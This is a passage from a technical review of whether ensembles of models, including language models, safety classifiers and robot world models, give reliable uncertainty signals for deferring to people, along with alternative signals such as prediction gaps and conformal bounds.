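| 1 trillion | 0.0052 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

The crossover is at about 1,000 trillion parameters per member, far beyond the 671 billion of the largest models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired. This estimate is extremely uncertain because the final exponent in the formula, 1/(α − γ), is about 19, so a small change in the fit can change the result by a factor of a thousand. When they vary only the irreducible loss, the crossover for Pythia pairs ranges from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters. For DataDecide models compared at equal training cost, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion, which current models can reach. If the larger model also gets more training data, as it would in the most efficient use of the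 same compute, the crossover given by the formula is later.

On ordinary text, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, though the gap generally narrowed as the models got larger. One pair of DataDecide models shows how much the result depends on the comparison.

| Models | Parameters | Loss (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of two | 371 million each | 0.5594 |
| Larger model, same amount of data | 759 million | 0.5650 |
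| Larger model, more data, same training cost as the pair | 598 million | 0.5594 |

The pair beat the larger model trained on the same amount of data, although neither member did so alone. The pair only tied the larger model trained on more data. Both larger models were checkpoints from unfinished training schedules, so they may have performed worse than they would have if training had finished.

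Ensembles did better on specialized text, such as chess games, folk tunes, written codes for molecules and computer-checkable proofs. The spread there could be several times higher than on web text, and many ensembles beat single models with the same budget. This is hard to reconcile with Abe and colleagues' results for image classifiers. If an ensemble loses to a larger model on ordinary text but beats it on chess games, it handles the change in text better than its ordinary performance would suggest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues didn't test this directly, and the models may have seen similar text in pretraining. Their results are still a reason to test language models on unfamiliar inputs before applying the image result to them.

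### When training text is scarce

Ensembles most clearly outperform a single larger model in experiments where models train many times on the same small body of text. In this setting, a larger model can memorize the text and get worse on anything new.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by tuning each size separately, which required weight decay up to about 30 times stronger than usual. The loss then fell steadily with size, and they extrapolated it to an infinitely large model. They also extrapolated the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models to infinitely many members.

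| What grows without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| The size of one model | 3.43 |
| The number of members | 3.34 |
| The number of members, with settings tuned for a large ensemble | 3.27 |

Three members, with 900 million parameters in total, already did better than 3.43, so by this estimate no single model trained with the tuned recipe could match them, however large. Repeating the single-model experiments with other seeds changed the estimated limits by at most 0.02, much less than the gap.

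Large ensembles did better when each member trained for longer and with less weight decay than was best for a single model, which made the members overfit more. A developer who tunes one model and copies its settings to every member may therefore lose part of the benefit of ensembling.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) explain why pooling helps with overfitting in random-feature models trained repeatedly on the same examples. Late in training, each member's own error keeps growing, but the error the members share stays bounded. Pooling reduces the members' own errors, so an ensemble can often train for longer before its loss rises. The growth appears when each model has as many trainable weights as there are examples. Dern and colleagues study members with more features than examples, so the two theories don't contradict each other.

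Yang and colleagues also trained language models on 100 million tokens. An ensemble of four had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model twice as wide, for the same training compute. Larger models begin to overfit after fewer passes through the data, so some of this gap might come from training the wider model for too long. This objection applies less to the comparison by Kim and colleagues, who tuned the number of passes and the weight decay for each model size.

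In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) also trained on 100 million tokens. Their recipe lowered the loss by more than 0.15 nats compared with earlier recipes, and the loss kept falling as they used more compute for ensembling. The recipe also adjusts settings such as weight decay as models grow, so the improvement isn't due to ensembling alone.

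These experiments used far less text than developers normally use for pretraining. Kim and colleagues predict that the advantage will persist with more text, but that is an extrapolation. Fine-tuning may be closer to the experiments' conditions, since a developer often has few labeled examples and trains on them repeatedly. But the main experiments used separately pretrained members, whose errors can differ more than those of members fine-tuned from one pretrained model.

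One experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to fine-tuning. They continued pretraining a language model on mathematical text and found that an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion. The improvement combines the benefits of repeating the data and pooling the models, and the experiment doesn't compare the ensemble with a larger model.

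They also trained one model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight such models. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size, and its loss was below the 3.43 limit for an infinitely large model. Running this one model takes much less compute than running the ensemble, but a developer who wants to use disagreement for deferral would still have to run several members on each input.

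## Errors that more varied members would still miss

Varying the members helps when at least one of them has learned what the others missed. If none of them represents the fact that decides the outcome, they can all agree on a wrong answer, as the separately pretrained reward models did about lists. Some of the clearest evidence comes from robotics, because experimenters can change one physical fact and measure whether the members' disagreement changes.

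### Disagreement on a slippery floor

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tests an ensemble of world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A frozen pretrained image encoder turns each camera image into features. A smaller network, the predictor, uses up to three recent images and the planned action to predict the next features. The ensemble's three predictors share the encoder but have different starting weights and training samples.

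Khan and Šiljak measured disagreement as the spread of the predicted features. To measure error in physical terms, they trained another small network to estimate the block's position from the features, then compared that estimate with the true position in the simulator.

On familiar scenes, disagreement among members tracked the errors of one-step predictions well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. But a planner has to predict many steps ahead, using each prediction as the input for the next, and by step 15 the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

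Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change. The predictors still received real images and predicted one step ahead, so they had a chance to detect the change. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its level in the unchanged run.

| Change | Physical error | Gap between predicted and observed features | Disagreement |
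|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, as it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | n/a | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The lighting change didn't alter the physics, but it raised disagreement more than any physical change did. The 1.04 comes from estimating the block's position in differently lit images. No predictor could have anticipated the shove, so disagreement at that moment is not a fair test. But two steps later, when the images showed the displaced block, disagreement was 0.74 of its normal level.

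An alarm set to go off in 5% of runs under unchanged conditions went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A deferral rule with that threshold would have triggered requests for help less often after the floor became dangerous.

The block's speed doesn't explain the fall in disagreement. Disagreement usually rose when the block moved more, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor.

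### Why the predictors had nothing to disagree about

One possible explanation is that the encoder lost the information. Khan and Šiljak tested this by training a classifier to tell slippery-floor runs from normal ones, using the same features the predictors received. It reached an AUROC of 0.77, so the features carried at least some evidence of the change, though they did not rule out that the classifier relied on where the block ended up rather than on how it slid. For the change in friction, the AUROC was only 0.60 from the features and 0.88 from the raw images, so the encoder was part of the problem in that case.

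They next tested whether the predictors used the block's motion, the main evidence that a floor is slippery. They replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all motion from the input. On the slippery floor, this raised the three predictors' errors by only 2% to 3% and slightly lowered the error of the fully trained predictor released by the model's original developers.

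To check whether the predictors used the earlier images at all, Khan and Šiljak also replaced them with images from a different run. Errors rose by 6% to 65% across the models and floors tested, and disagreement rose by about a quarter. The predictors were therefore using the content of the earlier images, but they made little use of how the block had moved between them.

On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the three predictors needed little more than the current image and the action to predict what happens next. Friction was the same in every training example, so they could also fit the data without representing it. When friction changed, all three kept predicting as though the floor were normal.

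### Would more variety help?

Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would still miss these errors. Different starting weights can change how members extrapolate from the evidence they use, but can't make them respond to evidence that none of them uses. Khan and Šiljak have not confirmed this experimentally, since they did not test members with different encoders.

The argument is convincing for changes of seed but weaker for other kinds of variety. A member trained on floors with varying friction might learn to use the block's motion, and it would then disagree with the others on a slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak think such training would very likely fix this case, but they worry that the next change may involve something else that stayed constant in training.

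Some errors occur because the input lacks a fact needed to make the right prediction. Suppose a command is safe only if the server has a working backup, and every safety classifier in an ensemble receives just the text of the command. Classifiers from five developers would have no more information about the backup than five copies of one classifier. A developer can check for this problem by collecting pairs of cases that differ only in the deciding fact and testing whether any member's prediction changes. If none does, the developer can fix the problem by giving the members that fact or writing a rule that requires the system to always ask about it.

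The experiment is limited to one simulated task and an ensemble of three members, which received about 5% of the released predictor's training steps. Better-trained members might disagree more or less. The released predictor also neglected motion, but it is a single model, so there is no disagreement to measure.

Results from other world models are mixed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five predictors on a frozen encoder of the same kind. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error in the predicted features when the actions resembled those in training, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose imagined sequences tend to drift back toward familiar states. When a sequence started somewhere unfamiliar, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its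 usual level, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. In familiar scenes, Khan and Šiljak instead found that disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps but ranked errors poorly.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) reports the best result for disagreement, from a test of a released model of a four-legged robot. The model's five members were small output heads on one shared network, and each member shared 89% of its weights with the others. Over the first 100 imagined steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90. This correlation may be high partly because it pools all the steps and both quantities grow over time, but disagreement also ranked errors better than the step count did. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the step count did as well as disagreement.

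Singh's data may have included the model's own training runs, and the robot did not face a changed world. The result therefore shows that closely related members can rank familiar errors well, but they could still miss a slippery floor. Even on these data, the disagreement understated the error, since the average error one step ahead was 8.3 times as large. In Singh's own versions of the model, training the members as separate networks roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement after 100 steps, but the ensembles remained overconfident.

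### A theoretical objection to disagreement between seeds

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement between seeds reflects how the members were trained rather than their epistemic uncertainty. One proof concerns models trained across many related problems until they all reach the best possible prediction. If a coin flip decides the answer to a question and the input doesn't reveal the result, the best prediction is 50%, so every well-trained member gives 50% and they don't disagree. Yet the uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who saw the coin would know the answer.

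Young tested a version with added noise, where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. During training, the mutual information of ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats.

The other proof concerns models trained on one fixed dataset that doesn't determine all their weights. A small case shows how it works. Suppose each member predicts

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and the only training example has x = (1, 0) and the answer 3. Each member starts with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves w₁ to 3. It never changes w₂, because x₂ is zero in the only example.

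For the new input (1, 1), each member predicts 3 plus its own starting value of w₂. The variance between members is therefore α². In general,

variance between members = α² · ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of the input x that no combination of training examples covers. For (1, 1), that part is (0, 1), which has a squared length of 1.

The correct uncertainty depends on what we know about the true w₂ before training. If that knowledge is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² · ‖Px‖², and disagreement is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)².

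| Starting scale α | Variance between members at (1, 1) | Correct variance if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

The rows use the same data and differ only in one training setting, which changes the apparent uncertainty by a factor of 10,000.

Several of the proofs' assumptions are open to challenge. The coin-flip proof needs members that have all converged on a single best prediction, which may not happen when an ensemble is trained briefly on one dataset. The linear proof assumes that the model has no hidden layers, the data have no noise, and training continues until the fit is exact. A developer could also choose α to match τ, and Young acknowledges earlier work showing that, with suitable starting weights and training, an ensemble's members can be a fair sample of the plausible models. But nobody knows the right τ for the weights of a large neural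 network.

A stronger defense is that deferral needs only the right order, but in the linear example this works only if the true weights are equally uncertain. In that case, α multiplies the disagreement on every input by the same factor, so the ranking is still perfect and a developer can adjust the threshold. If we add a third weight and τ is 10 for w₂ and 0.1 for w₃, the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have correct variances of 100 and 0.04. The variances between members are α² and 4α², so disagreement ranks the two inputs in the wrong order.

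These defenses work less well for a fine-tune ensemble. If w₂ is a pretrained weight, it starts at the same value in every member, say 0.7. Every member then predicts 3.7 for (1, 1), so they don't disagree, whatever the true answer is. Real fine-tuning adds back some variety, but the shared starting weights remove the main source of disagreement in this example.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) object more broadly in *Position* that ensembles' uncertainty estimates leave out any bias that all members share. In a simulation, they trained networks to fit a curve with sharp bends. Regularization, which discourages complicated fits, made the networks miss the bends in the same way. The networks disagreed little at the bends, and the ensemble's estimates counted the error as random noise in the data.

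*JUCAL* (2026) responds to a similar criticism by arguing that the problem vanishes once the models are flexible enough. Jiménez and colleagues accept that a flexible network can in principle represent the right answer, but point out that regularization and limited data can still keep it from learning that answer. The slippery floor case supports them, since Khan and Šiljak argue that their predictors had the capacity to compute motion but no reason to learn it. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

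### Signals to use beside disagreement

Other signals can detect some of the errors that all members share. For deferral, they have to be available before the system acts.

| Signal | Available before acting? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a prediction and what happened | No, only before later actions | An earlier action with an observable outcome |
| Conformal bound on that gap | Yes, from earlier outcomes | Earlier cases that resemble this one |
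| Distance from the training data | Yes | Features that show the difference |
| Separate model that predicts errors | Yes | Known errors of a similar kind |

#### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The gap between prediction and outcome responds to shared errors because it compares predictions with what actually happened. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, an alarm based on this gap detected 85% of the strongest shoves, while one based on disagreement detected 6%. But the gap-based alarm went off only after the shove, so a similar alarm couldn't stop an agent whose first action deletes the only backup.

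Comparing predictions with results is more useful when an agent takes many small steps. Before a risky command, the agent could run a harmless one, such as listing the files in a folder, and check the result against its prediction. If the two differed greatly, the agent would have reason to ask the operator before continuing.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the gap between predicted and observed features to control robots. After each step, their system uses this gap to estimate how wrong the next prediction might be. It then searches within that range of error for the most dangerous plausible outcome, and a backup controller takes over if that outcome looks unsafe. A system could instead ask a person at that point.

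In one test, a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. An ensemble's disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed, but the prediction gap rose as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough to steer away.

Disagreement worked better when the unfamiliar element was part of the model's input. In another test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the arm jerked suddenly, a safety system based on disagreement and Cao and Bansal's system both prevented many failures. The jerk was an unusual action, and the model receives actions as input. When the camera images arrived late instead, Cao and Bansal's system prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

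#### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a bound on the next one. If n past errors are sorted from smallest to largest and the permitted miss rate is α, the bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 past errors and a miss rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest. The next error will be within the bound at least 90% of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the cases are equally likely. A new kind of floor or server breaks that assumption.

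Cao and Bansal use an adaptive version, which changes the permitted miss rate after every step:

next rate = current rate + λ · (target rate − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With their target of 0.2 and λ of 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.20 to 0.16, which makes the next bound wider. A success raises it to 0.21.

This rule's guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it covers only the average over many steps. After T steps, the share of misses is within (0.8 + 0.05)/(0.05 · T) of the target. This margin is 17 percentage points after 100 steps, so as many as 37% of the errors could exceed their bounds. After 1,000 steps, it is 1.7 points. Cao and Bansal also cap the bound, and their guarantee for the capped version does assume exchangeability.

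The bound is ready before the next action, but it can't account for a danger that didn't show in earlier outcomes. In a related method, Singh multiplied the disagreement itself by a factor fitted separately for each number of steps ahead. This corrected much of the overconfidence on the released model but gave mixed results on new data. Because all disagreements at a given step are multiplied by the same factor, their order also stays the same, so the method doesn't help find errors that disagreement ranks too low.

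#### Distance from the training data

Before it acts, a system can measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. But a single image of a slippery floor may look exactly like one of a normal floor. In Vakalis's tests on two other families of world models, distance ranked errors less well than disagreement, with correlations of 0.521 against 0.776 in one family and 0.140 against 0.417 in the other. Averaging the two signals was slightly worse than using disagreement alone, although the same average had helped in the family used to develop it.

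Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why distance in feature space can fail to identify unfamiliar data. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and using distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537. Even when some features distinguish the unfamiliar data, many irrelevant features may hide the difference. Selecting the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but that required examples of the unfamiliar data.

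Distance measured in a shared checkpoint's features misses the same errors as the ensemble. A developer can catch some of them by using information from outside the model. For example, a system could defer whenever a server runs software absent from the fine-tuning data, even if every classifier is confident.

#### Predicting errors directly

*DEUP* (2021) proposes training a second model to predict epistemic uncertainty directly, because the spread of an ensemble doesn't account for bias. The second model learns from the first model's errors on held-out data. It can therefore learn where the ensemble's members all tend to be wrong together, and its prediction is available before the system acts.

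An error predictor needs labeled examples of the errors the classifiers share and an input that distinguishes those errors from correct decisions. If the classifiers wrongly approve commands that delete backups, a few hundred labeled cases might teach the predictor to flag such commands. But if the predictor uses the same frozen features as the classifiers, it lacks the same information, and more labels won't supply it.
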